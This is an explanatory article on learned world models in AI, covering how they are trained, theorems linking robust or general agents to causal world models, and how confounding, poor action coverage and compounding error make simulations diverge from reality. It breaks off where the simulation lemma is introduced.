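# World models and adaptability in AI: how far a learned simulation can be trusted to match reality

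## What a world model is and what ties it to reality

A world model is a learned component of an AI system that predicts how an environment will change, usually in response to a particular action. The environment may be a street, a kitchen, a web page or a room with people in it. A world model learns its rules from data, such as video, sensor logs and records of what earlier actions led to, whereas engineers write the rules of an ordinary simulator by hand. World models are attractive largely because predicting an attempt takes only some computing, while a robot that learns by physical trial and error breaks things and needs real time for every attempt.

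Beyond that, usage varies widely. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory reports in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) that there is no consensus on what a world model is, what it should predict or how to build one. People now apply the label to video generators, explorable 3D scenes and parts of robot controllers.

The idea is much older than these systems. According to Mint, the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested in 1943 that organisms carry a "small-scale model" of the world in their heads and try out hypotheses on it before acting. Jürgen Schmidhuber brought the term into machine learning in 1990, with neural networks that helped train an agent by predicting future observations. Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture, from the same years, combined real experience, model learning, planning and acting in one loop. Interest revived in 2018, when David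 Ha and Schmidhuber trained agents inside simulations generated by a learned model, and again in 2022, when Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, put a predictive world model at the centre of his proposal for autonomous machines.

### A delivery robot in a busy shop

Suppose a wheeled robot carries orders from a shop's stockroom to customers at the counter. The *state* of the shop is everything about it that affects what happens next, including where the trolleys stand, how slippery the floor is, and whether the man at the yoghurt shelf is about to step backwards. The robot has no direct access to the state. It has only *observations*, in this case camera images and wheel readings, which leave a lot out. Mint gives the example of a broken freezer at the back of a shop that is spoiling the fish while no camera records it.

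An *action* is a command that the robot can issue, such as "forward" or "stop". A *transition* is the change from one state to the next. Researchers describe it with p(s′ | s, a), the probability of the next state s′ given the present state s and the action a. The *policy* is the robot's rule for choosing actions. A *rollout* is a sequence of predicted steps, each fed back as input to the next. The model predicts the shop half a second ahead, uses that prediction to predict another half-second, and continues until the imagined robot reaches the counter.

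*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) distinguishes the environment (this shop) from the task (this errand), which matters when discussing adaptation. Because the state is hidden, Zhu's basic world model predicts the next observation from the whole history of observations and actions. That history helps the robot work out where things are, and it is the robot's only evidence about which shop it is in, since two branches of a chain can look alike on camera but have quite different floors.

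### How the model learns, and where reality comes in

Suppose a member of staff has driven the robot by remote control for some months, and the robot has logged each image, each command and the image that followed. A training program goes through this log one transition at a time. An encoder turns the current image into a list of numbers, the *latent* representation. A predictor uses these numbers and the logged command to predict what came next. The program compares the prediction with what the camera recorded half a second later and expresses the mismatch as a single number, the loss. It then slightly adjusts the parameters of the encoder and predictor in the direction that would have made the loss smaller. After many millions of these corrections, the predictions are usually good in situations like those in the log.

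Reality enters this loop only through the recorded next image. The log is *observational data*, meaning that it shows what happened when somebody acted for their own reasons. Its contents depend on the driver's habits, called the *behaviour policy*. If the driver always slowed down near children, the log contains no case of the robot passing a child at full speed. The model will still produce a prediction for that case if a planner queries it, but no recorded outcome has ever been available to correct that prediction.

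Designers disagree about whether to compare the prediction with the actual next image as pixels or as compressed representations. In the formulas here, E is the encoder, F the predictor, o the current image, a the action and o′ the next image. A model that predicts pixels also needs a decoder D, which turns latent numbers back into an image, and its loss is the size of D(F(E(o), a)) − o′. LeCun's alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), has no decoder. It runs the next image through the encoder as well and minimises the size of F(E(o), a) − E(o′). The argument for JEPA is that a pixel model wastes effort on details such as the print on every yoghurt label, most of which is irrelevant to getting a parcel to the counter.

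Compression also carries risks. In *Critiques of World Models*, Xing, Deng and colleagues (2025) prove that the second loss can reach zero without the model learning anything about the shop. This happens if the encoder maps every image to the same constant and the predictor always outputs that constant. To prevent this, builders of JEPA systems add terms to the loss that force the representations to spread out. Xing and colleagues consider these terms hard to tune and understand, while Zhu cites a recent system, LeWorldModel, that trains stably with one of them. Zhu also describes a subtler risk, that the representation keeps whatever is easy to predict and drops what the decision depends on. In the shop, it could keep the shelves but drop the child, whose next step is hard to predict.

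Pixel models fail in a different way. The Shanghai AI Laboratory team notes that a generator can produce strikingly realistic video and still be an unreliable simulator if it does not keep track of hidden state or the effects of actions. So footage that looks right to a human viewer is poor evidence that the model is useful for control.

Language models are a third kind of predictor, and whether they count as world models is contested. Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist whose company World Labs builds 3D world models, calls them "wordsmiths in the dark". *Cognitively Inspired Energy-Based World Models* (2024), by contrast, classes them as a special type of world model in which the observed text stands in for the state and there is no separate action input. Zhu points out that their training text often describes what people did and what happened as a result, so learning to predict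 the next word can teach a model something about consequences. Mint cites as evidence a 2023 experiment in which researchers trained a language model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, found the positions of the pieces represented inside the network, and could edit them there. But a list of Othello moves completely determines the board, which no text does for a shop floor.

LeCun's case against text rests partly on volume. Xing and colleagues attribute to his school the estimate that a four-year-old has taken in about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data, while a modern language model is trained on 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes of text. These figures are so close that the argument must depend mainly on what the bytes contain. Xing and colleagues fairly reply that video is highly redundant, while text records motives, norms and regrets that cameras can't capture, and a robot working among customers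 needs some of both kinds of information.

### Where the actions come from

Most video has no commands attached. Footage of shoppers, for example, shows what people did but doesn't include commands that a robot could send to its wheels. A model trained only on such footage predicts what usually comes next, averaged over what the people in it tended to do. Zhu notes that this limits the model's use for planning.

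Developers can add missing actions to video in several ways. They can collect a smaller set of recordings with known commands, train an *inverse dynamics model* to infer each command from the images before and after it, and use that model to label the rest. Google DeepMind's Genie instead learns its own codes for different kinds of change between frames. These codes make the video steerable, but somebody must still connect them to real motor commands. Inferred actions can also be wrong, since several commands may lead to the same image, and the robot's body may be unable to make a predicted movement. Some developers prefer to record the actions directly. ACE Robotics, a Chinese firm, is partnering with shops and factories where participants can wear sensors while cameras follow their hands and fingers, according to CNA's *How AI ‘world models’ are helping robots learn to adapt*. Its chairman,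 Wang Xiaogang, estimates that about 10 million hours of data could eventually be needed, roughly 100 times what the company has.

### What developers do with it

The most direct use of a world model is planning. At the mouth of an aisle, the robot's planner generates several sequences of commands, the model predicts the outcome of each, and the planner picks the one predicted to end closest to the goal. The robot then carries out only the first command, takes a new image and plans again. Engineers call this model predictive control, and its great advantage is that the robot can correct the last prediction with a new observation at every step.

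Developers can also train a policy inside the model. The robot's policy practises on thousands of imagined trips, a reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The trained policy acts immediately, without planning, and may outperform the driver whose log the model learned from. However, the policy receives no new observations during an imagined trip, so it adapts to the model's errors as readily as to its accurate predictions.

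The last use is testing, in which a developer runs a finished policy in the model and measures how often it succeeds. Yang (2026), in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, argues for this in fields where real trials are slow or risky, with occasional real trials to check the agent and improve the model. Under Yang's definition, a world model has to predict the dynamics, the rewards and the mix of tasks. A test score can therefore be wrong because the simulated floor has too much grip, because the scorer counts a near miss as a success, or because the simulated customers order different things from real ones. Practice and testing in the model are both *closed loop*, meaning that the policy's actions change what it sees next.

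### Adaptable to what?

The main promise of world models is adaptability, which can mean several things. The easiest to picture is taking on a new task in the same place. For example, the robot might have to bring returned goods back from the counter. The shop works as it did before, so a planner needs only a new goal and can use the model unchanged.

A changed environment is harder, because the transition itself is different. For example, the manager might move the shelves or wax the floor, or the chain might send the robot to another branch. Researchers call such a difference between training conditions and conditions of use *distribution shift*. The old model is now wrong in places, and adapting means finding and correcting those errors.

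People's habits and norms also vary. Customers in another city may stand closer together, pass on the other side, or expect a machine to wait for them. They also react to the robot, and may behave differently once they have learned how it behaves. Zhang et al. (2025), in *World Models Should Prioritize the Unification of Physical and Social Dynamics*, want future models to combine physical laws with social dynamics, which they describe as "subjective, evolving, and context-dependent". The Shanghai AI Laboratory researchers would model only bounded settings with known participants and rules, such as a small team, arguing that whole societies change in response to predictions about them. CNA reports that Huawei collects data in different cities so that its driving system is trained on varied driving behaviour. That is sensible, but it leaves open how the system would cope with a city outside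 the data.

Proponents make strong claims for world models. LeCun, who left Meta in November 2025 and has raised about $1bn for his company AMI, does not expect "generalized reliable agentic systems until they're based on world models", according to an interview quoted in TechSpot's *Yann LeCun says xAI is "kind of a failure"*. Xing and colleagues dispute nearly every detail of his design but share the hope. They argue that real environments share mechanisms, so a scuba diver's experience would help on the moon, and a machine with a world model could likewise act in unfamiliar places without further training. Wang told CNA that a robot with a world model can do some new tasks "because it can understand how our world has evolved". LeCun and Wang both run companies that build these systems. The claims concern new tasks and new places far more than new people, and they describe a research goal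 more than a result. In 2023, Dawid and LeCun's *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* listed assistants that learn reliable world models among the things society still lacked.

### What holds the simulation to the world

A simulation may drift from reality once it runs by itself. Xing and colleagues raise this concern about JEPA. They show that a small error among compressed representations does not in general guarantee agreement with what the agent would observe, and on this narrow point they seem to be right. They recommend the pixel-style loss because it "anchors" the model to sensory data, but it does so only during training, on recorded transitions. In a rollout, neither design has a next image to compare with, and each step builds on the one before. Google's Project Genie, which generates explorable scenes from a prompt, runs for at most 60 seconds before its simulations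 begin to degrade, Mint reports. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LeCun, raises a more basic objection in *Marcus weighs in (mostly) for LeCun*. He argues that a usable world model needs explicit, retrievable knowledge of objects, places and causes, and that LeCun's networks are too opaque to supply it.

When a world model fails to match reality, at least three different things can go wrong, and evidence about one is of little use in judging the others. The most obvious is a wrong prediction, as when the model predicts that the man at the yoghurt shelf will stand still and he steps back. In *World Reasoning Arena*, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested a range of world models and video generators and found that they simulated an agent's own actions better than changes to its surroundings, by 11.5% on average. *PAN* (2025), which presents a world model along the lines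 that Xing favours, uses the same benchmark and separately measures the accuracy of a simulated action, coherence over many steps and usefulness for planning.

Prediction error and ranking error need to be treated separately because the size of a model's prediction error does not determine whether it ranks options correctly. Suppose the route past the dairy shelves takes 50 seconds and the route past the tills takes 45. A model that predicts 70 and 65 is off by 20 seconds on both but still picks the faster route, while one that predicts 44 and 46 is much more accurate but picks the slower route. If a planner or a training algorithm searches through thousands of options, it may well settle on one that looks best only because the model is wrong about it. Researchers call this *model exploitation*.

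The remaining gap arises when a simulation is used to judge another system. Suppose a supplier offers the shop two robot policies. In simulation, the robot hits a customer once in 10,000 trips under the first policy and once in 5,000 under the second. On the real floor, the figures are one in 500 and one in 250. The simulation ranked the policies correctly, but a manager who approved the first as safe enough underestimated its collision rate by a factor of twenty. A robot that plans its route badly gets a new image within a second that can reveal the mistake, whereas the manager finds out only after the robot is already among the customers. That delay is one reason for the calls for measurement standards.

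## Theory: what adapting requires and what observation alone can supply

Researchers at Google DeepMind have asked what an agent must have learned if it already adapts well, whereas most developers start with a world model and ask how far it will help a robot adapt. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that copes with changes to its environment, and *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers one that achieves many different goals in an unchanged environment. Both papers prove that anyone who could query the agent's choices widely enough could use them to reconstruct a model of its environment, even if its designers never built one in.

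The results bear on an old dispute in robotics. In 1991 Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour needs only a direct loop between perception and action. Many agents have since learned a wide range of tasks without an explicit world model. If the theorems apply to these agents, the agents contain a model anyway, somewhere in whatever produces their actions. The theorems establish less about how accurate that model is, and they don't explain how an agent could have acquired it.

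### Coping with a changed environment

Richens and Everitt describe the environment with a causal Bayesian network. This is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects, together with the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. An ordinary statistical model covers only which things tend to occur together, while a causal network also predicts the effect of an *intervention*, an action that sets a variable from outside, regardless of what normally determines its value. Researchers write do(X = x) for setting the variable X to the value x. To predict the effect, they delete every arrow into X, fix X at x and leave the rest of the network unchanged.

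The agent in this theorem sees some of the variables, makes one decision and receives a score. Its *regret* is the gap between its expected score and the best possible one. A *shift* changes one or more variables by a rule that doesn't depend on the other variables, such as wetting the floor, moving every shelf by a metre or adding noise to a sensor. Random mixtures of such changes also count as shifts. The agent knows which shift has happened but gets no practice under it. This makes its task easier than in real life, so an agent facing an unexpected change would need at least the same knowledge.

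A further assumption is that the decision does not alter the conditions that determine its own score. This holds for a program that labels photographs but not for a robot that gets in people's way. Another is that the best policy depends on the environment, since otherwise an agent could succeed while knowing nothing about it.

If an agent has zero regret under every mixture of shifts, then for almost all environments its choices determine the complete causal network over the variables that influence the score. The exceptions need exact coincidences among the probabilities, so an environment drawn at random has zero probability of being one. If the agent's regret is small but not zero, its choices determine an approximate network. This network may lack weak causal links, and the errors in its probabilities grow in proportion to the regret. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that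 an accurate causal model is enough to find low-regret policies.

The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent switches from one choice to another. Suppose the delivery robot must choose between the dairy aisle and the route past the tills. The dairy route earns 1 point if the aisle is clear and 0 if it is blocked, while the tills always earn 0.6. A researcher who knows these scores wants to find p, the chance that a yoghurt promotion leaves the aisle blocked. The robot takes the tills when the shop runs the promotion and the dairy route when staff keep the aisle clear. The researcher then gives the robot a lottery, in which the shop runs the promotion with probability q and staff keep the aisle clear otherwise. As q rises from zero, the robot takes the dairy route until q reaches 4/7 (about 57%), then switches to the tills. At that point the two routes must have the same expected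 score, so q(1 − p) + (1 − q) = 0.6, which gives p = 0.7.

The researcher repeats this with the promotion off, mixing in cases where staff deliberately block the aisle. A switch at q = 75% would put the chance of a blockage at 20%. Since 70% and 20% differ, the promotion affects the aisle, and the diagram needs a directed path from the promotion to the aisle. Extending this procedure backwards from the score recovers the rest of the network. The intuition, from an Alignment Forum post titled *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, is that to control an outcome despite disturbances, an agent must take account of the causes of that outcome, then the causes of those causes, and so on. Richens and Everitt also ran the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden variables, and recovered causal networks from the agents' choices alone.

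The paper's example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received some treatment. She can't experiment on the patients to relearn her job. To keep making good decisions, she has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce the symptoms she sees.

The assumption that a decision does not affect the environment excludes most robots, but later work has removed it. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) prove in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* that the result still holds when the agent's actions change the environment on which its score depends. A related paper, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), gives the example of a self-driving car, which takes up space in a lane and so affects traffic and other drivers' behaviour.

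### Meeting many goals in the same environment

For the second theorem, Richens and colleagues hold the environment fixed and vary the goal. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities never change. They also assume that the agent sees the whole state, has at least two actions available, and always makes the same choice in the same situation.

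A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. In each sub-goal, the agent must reach a certain state, or take a certain action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent's *failure rate*, δ, measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the highest achievable probability.

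Let p be the true probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and let p̂ be the estimate recovered from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues prove that

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For example, suppose a transition has a true probability of 30% and an agent has a failure rate of 10%. If the agent can handle goals of depth 11, the error bound is about 22 percentage points, which is nearly useless. The bound falls to about 7 points at depth 101 and about 2 at depth 1,001. Long goals matter more than a high success rate. Even for an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate, the bound at depth 1,001 is about 6.5 points.

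To recover a probability, a researcher sets the agent a peculiar kind of either-or goal. Suppose that when the robot drives forward at the mouth of the aisle, there is a 30% chance that somebody steps into its path. The researcher offers it two ways to succeed:

1. Turn the signal light on first, then make 100 attempts at the aisle, with somebody stepping into the path at most k times.
2. Leave the light off first, then make 100 attempts at the aisle, with somebody stepping into the path more than k times.

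The light has no effect on the shop and serves only to make the robot's first action reveal which alternative it has chosen. When k is 0, the second alternative is almost certain to succeed, so a competent robot leaves the light off. The researcher raises k one unit at a time and repeats the question. An optimal robot switches at k = 30, where "at most k" first becomes the likelier outcome (55% against 45%). The estimate is (30 − ½)/100, or 29.5%. A robot with a failure rate of 20% might switch anywhere from 29 to 31, giving an estimate between 28.5% and 30.5%. The researcher needs only the robot's first action, so the robot never has to make the 100 attempts. Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state yields the whole transition function.

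This theorem does not apply to an agent that pursues only immediate results. If every goal is to reach some set of states at the very next step, the agent has to know which action gives the best chance, but not how good that chance is. It would drive forward whether the chances of success were 90% for driving and 10% for waiting, or 51% and 49%. Richens and colleagues give the precise case in which all actions have identical effects. Every choice is then optimal, whatever the transition probabilities are, so the agent's choices carry no information about them. The either-or goal avoids this problem because it covers many attempts, and the researcher can vary k to estimate the probability.

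Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents trained on between 500 and 10,000 steps of experience. For the least experienced agents, the mean error of the recovered probabilities was 0.171 with short goals and 0.155 with the longest ones. For the most experienced, it fell from 0.066 to 0.031, so longer goals reduced the error more when the agent had more experience. Every agent failed some goals completely, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the average error still shrank with goal length at about the predicted rate.

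This tests the recovery procedure more than the claim about hidden models, because the agents planned with an explicit model they had learned and so certainly contained one. They had also learned from random actions, which provide unusually informative experience, very different from a log of a person doing a job.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that randomise. The first extension matters for any real shop, where the robot never has the full state. The second requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between two mutually exclusive alternatives, one of which must occur, succeeds half the time without knowing anything. Below that limit, an agent that randomises must still learn its environment, although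 the recovered estimates are less precise.

Cifuentes also reduces the number of goals the agent must be able to meet. The original either-or goal has to list every order in which the interruptions might occur, and 100 attempts allow 2¹⁰⁰ orders. His version compares only two strings at a time, and the error still shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n.

### Why new places demand more knowledge than new errands

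Richens and colleagues combine the two theorems to conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new tasks. This is because a transition function gives the probability of the whole next state but does not specify how the parts of that state affect one another within the step.

Suppose announcements over the shop's loudspeaker and crowds at the tills tend to appear in the same half-second step of the robot's model. The model gives the right probability for each combination, so a planner can choose good routes for any errand. Then the manager switches the loudspeaker off. The crowds will shrink if announcements of special offers had been drawing people to the tills, but grow if staff had been using the loudspeaker to call extra cashiers whenever a queue formed. Both explanations fit the same transition probabilities, so a robot that learned to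 do every errand well while the loudspeaker was on may be unable to tell which is correct.

A camera that recorded more often would sometimes help by showing which event came first, but it wouldn't help if a third factor, such as a bus arriving outside, had caused both. The transition function does contain some causal information, because it distinguishes between the robot's own actions. Richens and colleagues leave the question of how much to future work. Conversely, an agent whose choices are optimal under all the shifts in the 2024 theorem has enough information to find the best policy for any new objective in the same environment.

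This result is awkward for proponents of world models. The easiest success to demonstrate is a robot doing new errands in a familiar room, but a robot that does them all perfectly may still be unable to predict what would happen in the next room.

### How much accuracy the theorems guarantee

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free" path to general agents, and reasonably infer that developers can't avoid the problem of learning a model by leaving one out of the design. But this doesn't imply that a capable agent's model is reliable everywhere someone might want to use it.

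Relative to the true probability, the bound is loosest for rare events. If a manoeuvre ends in a collision once in 500 attempts (0.2%), the bound allows an error of about 0.67 percentage points for an agent with a failure rate of 10% and a goal depth of 101. That is more than three times the true value, so even an estimate of zero would satisfy the bound. To guarantee an error no larger than half the true rate, the agent would need to handle goals with more than 4,400 sub-goals. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents needn't learn some low-probability transitions at all. An agent can therefore do well on most goals without having learned about the accidents that most concern a safety assessor.

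The assumption that the agent can always return to an earlier state also excludes some important cases. The either-or goal depends on repeating the same attempt, which is impossible if the attempt has destroyed the robot or injured a customer. Fixed transition probabilities are a strong assumption too, at least when the agent works around people who change their behaviour as they get used to it.

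The theorem shows that the agent's choices encode the transition probabilities, but Richens and colleagues say explicitly that it doesn't show the agent planning with them. They still suggest that safety researchers could extract a model from a capable agent and use it to check the agent's plans. That could be valuable, but the agent would have to respond honestly and competently to thousands of artificial goals, and the extracted model would be most accurate about the situations the agent handles well.

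The 2024 theorem makes an even stronger assumption, that the agent has low regret under all mixtures of local changes to all the relevant variables. Few developers could test a robot against more than a tiny fraction of these. The theorem may be most useful in reverse, since it implies that an agent without an adequate causal model will perform badly under some change, although it doesn't identify which one.

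Neither theorem gives the agent a way to acquire the knowledge. Richens and Everitt state that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data and built-in assumptions don't determine. They cite the causal hierarchy theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues, according to which purely observational data are almost always insufficient to answer every question about interventions. Together, these results mean that a developer can't in general guarantee adaptability with recordings alone, however many there are.

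### How an accurate log can mislead a planner

Suppose a carmaker records human drivers on a street where people sometimes step out from behind parked vans. At 10% of the recorded moments there is a hazard, meaning a person who is about to step off the kerb. The drivers can often see feet below the van, but the car's camera is mounted too high to capture them. Drivers brake in 90% of the hazard cases and in 5% of the others. Someone steps out in every hazard case and in no others, whether or not the driver brakes. In 10,000 recorded moments, the counts would be as follows.

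| | Driver braked | Driver did not brake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard, pedestrian steps out | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| No hazard, nobody steps out | 450 | 8,550 | 9,000 |
| Total | 1,350 | 8,650 | 10,000 |

A pedestrian appeared after 900 of the 1,350 cases of braking (about 67%) and after 100 of the 8,650 cases without braking (about 1.2%). A world model trained on the camera images and pedal records will learn these rates. They are correct forecasts of what comes next in the log, and a passenger who feels the driver brake would be right to expect a pedestrian.

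The planner, however, has to predict what will happen if it applies the brakes itself, for reasons unrelated to whether a pedestrian is there. Forced braking is not evidence about what is behind the van, so the chance of a pedestrian stays at 10%. In symbols, P(pedestrian | brake) is 67%, while P(pedestrian | do(brake)) is 10%. Forcing the car not to brake also leaves the chance at 10%, whereas in the log it is 1.2% when the car doesn't brake.

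A planner that treated the log's correlations as cause and effect would avoid braking in order to keep people off the road. Building in the fact that brakes prevent collisions might not correct this. Suppose a braking car hits 5% of the pedestrians who step out, while a car that doesn't brake hits 90%. From the log, the planner would estimate the risk of a collision at 3.3% with braking and 1.0% without, when the true risks are 0.5% and 9%. If the car never braked, it would meet 1,000 pedestrians at speed in every 10,000 moments, ten times as many as the human drivers did.

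More recordings from the same drivers would make the estimate of 67% more precise without bringing it any closer to 10%. Testing the model on recordings held back from training wouldn't expose the problem either, because the same drivers produced those too. The order of events wouldn't help. Braking comes before the pedestrian in the log, but so does the hazard that led to both. On some streets, slowing cars do lead people to cross, and the counts of braking and pedestrians alone would fit that explanation equally well.

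Statisticians call a hidden common cause of this kind a *confounder*. The harm it does depends on how much of what the driver knew is missing from the model's input. If the camera had recorded the feet below the van, the model could have learned that a pedestrian appears after the feet do, whether or not the driver brakes. Better sensors therefore reduce the problem. But a human driver also uses sounds, eye contact and memories of the street, and a model may discard a detail its camera recorded.

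### Actions that the log barely contains

Even with perfect sensors, a log leaves out whatever the behaviour policy never did, such as driving the delivery robot past a child at full speed. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) calls this the *action-coverage gap* and treats it as a case of off-policy evaluation, which uses records of one policy to judge another and works only where the two policies overlap.

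Confounding and poor coverage are separate problems. In the braking example, the data includes plenty of cases of braking, but they mislead the planner because of confounding. Poor coverage is a shortage of cases. The table has only 100 moments in which a hazard was present and the driver didn't brake, and these would have to cover every speed, distance and type of road. If the drivers had braked for every hazard, there would be no such moments, and a tester would have no recorded cases for checking a less careful policy.

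The gap also widens as a rollout goes on. If a new policy chooses an unfamiliar action at only 2% of steps, it has about a 13% chance of completing a 100-step rollout without choosing one. Training makes this worse whenever the policy improves by departing from what people did, because the policy then relies on the model's predictions where the model has the least data to support them. Model exploitation tends to start in these regions.

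Oefinger and colleagues cite other researchers' findings that the reliability of action-conditioned predictions depends on the diversity of the training data, and that action-labelled data underrepresents most of the actions a policy chooses. They expect the problem to be less severe for simulators that rebuild a recorded scene, because developers can partly check the result against the recording. When a model generates entirely new scenes, developers have no recording to check against.

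### When a model treats its own actions as evidence

One mistaken prediction can lead to more when a model's own actions become part of its input. *Shaking the Foundations* (Ortega et al., 2021) analyses this problem in sequence models, which predict the next item in a record from all the earlier items. If a driving record contains both observations and actions, a model trained on it can both predict traffic and control the car. During training, the earlier actions were an expert's, so they were evidence of what the expert knew. Once the model is in control, the earlier actions are its own. If it still treats them as an expert's, it draws conclusions from its own choices as if they reflected expert knowledge. The report calls this a *delusion*.

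In the van example, this can happen within two steps. Suppose the model can't see behind the van, the hazard persists for several steps, and drivers decide afresh at each step with the same probabilities as before. The model starts with an estimated 10% chance of a hazard. It then happens to brake, perhaps only because drivers occasionally do. It treats its own braking as if a driver had braked and raises its estimate to 67%, which makes it likely to brake again. After a second step of braking, its estimate reaches 97%, although nothing has appeared on the camera and the true chance is still 10%.

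The opposite error, underestimating the hazard, is more dangerous. If the model happens not to brake, that alone lowers its estimated chance of a hazard to 1.2%, and a second step without braking lowers it to about 0.1%.

Ortega and colleagues' remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions. The observations that follow an action should change the model's estimate of the hidden situation, but the choice of action should not. They also show how to train a model to do this. A model trained on an expert's recorded actions learns to treat actions as evidence. If the model instead acts for itself while a teacher indicates what the expert would have done at each point, its own earlier actions carry no information about what the expert could see, and it learns not to draw conclusions from them. This requires an expert who is available to comment on the situations the model's actions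 lead to, which takes more effort than collecting logs.

If the model treats its braking as an intervention, the braking no longer counts as evidence that someone is behind the van, so the model's estimate correctly stays at 10%. But the model still has no information about whether anyone is behind this particular van.

### Interventions, varied data and causal assumptions

The most direct way to learn the effect of braking is to brake at random. On a closed track with dummies in place of pedestrians, a coin toss could decide when the car brakes. Braking would then be equally common with and without a hazard, and a pedestrian would appear after about 10% of stops. Fifty stops could be enough to expose an error as large as the one in this example, since a rate of 67% would predict about 33 pedestrians and the true rate about 5. Random actions also fill gaps in coverage. But nobody should decide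 by coin toss whether to brake on a public road, so experiments are hardest to run in the situations where mistakes are most dangerous.

An agent can learn more efficiently by choosing its experiments than by picking them at random. *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (2025), by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, presents an agent with a programmed curiosity that leads it to intervene to find out what causes what. The agent also allows for causal relations that change with circumstances. For instance, pushing a trolley moves it unless the wheels are locked, and the agent tries to learn both rules and the condition that switches between them. The researchers report that it handled unfamiliar contexts well in synthetic tasks and in a robot-arm task, where experimenting is less of a problem than it would be with customers.

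Developers who can't experiment often collect more varied data instead. This helps directly with coverage, since drivers with different habits produce different actions. It helps with confounding only if some of the variation in actions is unrelated to the hidden cause. Suppose the carmaker adds an equally long log from a nervous learner who brakes at half of all moments, regardless of hazards. In the combined data, a pedestrian follows braking 22% of the time, which is much closer to the correct 10% than before but still more than double it. If the carmaker also records who was driving, an analyst who knows that the learner brakes indiscriminately can get the right answer from the learner's log alone.

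Data from different places can work in a similar way. Richens and Everitt point out that if a change to one variable alters the distribution of another, observing the environments with and without the change can in principle reveal the causal direction. For the shop, recordings from a branch that differs only in having no loudspeaker would help. Real branches tend to differ in many ways, so somebody still has to judge which difference accounts for the result.

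The remaining option is to make causal assumptions. If a log records the hazard, and the hazard is the only common cause, an analyst can calculate the chance of a pedestrian separately for moments with and without a hazard, then weight the two results by how common those moments are. With the figures above, this gives the correct answer without an experiment: (100% × 0.1) + (0% × 0.9) = 10%. The calculation fails if there is another, unrecorded common cause, which the analyst may not be able to detect from the log.

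Some researchers build assumptions of this kind into the world model. *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (2026) observes that the compressed representations in predictive models are often tangled and only weakly aligned with the underlying causes. The paper adds a module that forces these representations to follow a causal diagram without loops, and reports better generalisation and more consistent answers to "what if" questions than comparable models without the module. But many such diagrams are possible, and whether the module uses the right one depends on the training data and the method's assumptions.

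*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) offers a way to plan once a causal model is available. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of an agent that can't see the whole state of its environment. The framework treats each shift as an intervention on the causal model, so a developer can specify a change and calculate how well a policy would perform under it. If the agent doesn't know which change has occurred, it keeps a running estimate of both its situation and the kind of environment it is in, and the paper proves that an established family of planning methods still works. The framework assumes the causal model is correct, so a robot whose model reversed the causal arrow between loudspeaker and crowd would do the same calculations and wrongly prepare for shorter queues.

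## Theory: how small prediction errors lead to wrong choices

Good experiments and plentiful data can remove the large causal mistakes, but a learned model will still be slightly wrong almost everywhere. How much these errors matter depends on how many predictions the planner chains together and how extensively it searches for the best-looking plan.

### How errors grow during a rollout

Suppose the model's first half-second prediction puts the delivery robot 1 cm to the left of where it really ends up. The second prediction starts from that wrong position and adds its own error. It may also magnify the first error, for instance if that 1 cm makes the simulated robot clip a trolley that the real one just misses. Researchers call this build-up *compounding error*.

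*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains the growth with a number L, the largest factor by which a single step can multiply the distance between two states. If no one-step error exceeds ε, the error after H steps is at most ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)). For a one-step error of 1 cm and a ten-second rollout of 20 steps, that limit is 20 cm when L is 1 and 57 cm when L is 1.1. When L is 0.9, the limit stays below 10 cm however long the rollout runs, because each step shrinks the errors already made. This happens with a trolley on a guide rail, since the rail corrects small sideways errors. Errors can grow when predicting a crowd, because one person's sidestep may change everyone else's path.

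Errors compound partly because of how the model is trained. The usual loss scores predictions that start from real recorded images, so the model is never trained to continue from its own slightly wrong output. Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, propose a model that takes a whole sequence of actions and predicts the outcome directly, without feeding back intermediate predictions. *A Multi-step Loss Function for Robust Learning of the Dynamics* (2024) keeps the one-step model but trains it on rollouts, with a weighted penalty for the error at each future step. Both approaches learn from sequences of actions, and a log contains far fewer examples of each sequence than of each single action. With five possible commands, there are almost 10 million ten-step sequences.

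### From wrong predictions to wrong values

A wrong position costs nothing unless it changes the robot's score. The *simulation lemma*, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, limits how far a policy's score in the model can differ from its score in reality. It uses these quantities:

- π is the policy and s the state it starts from.
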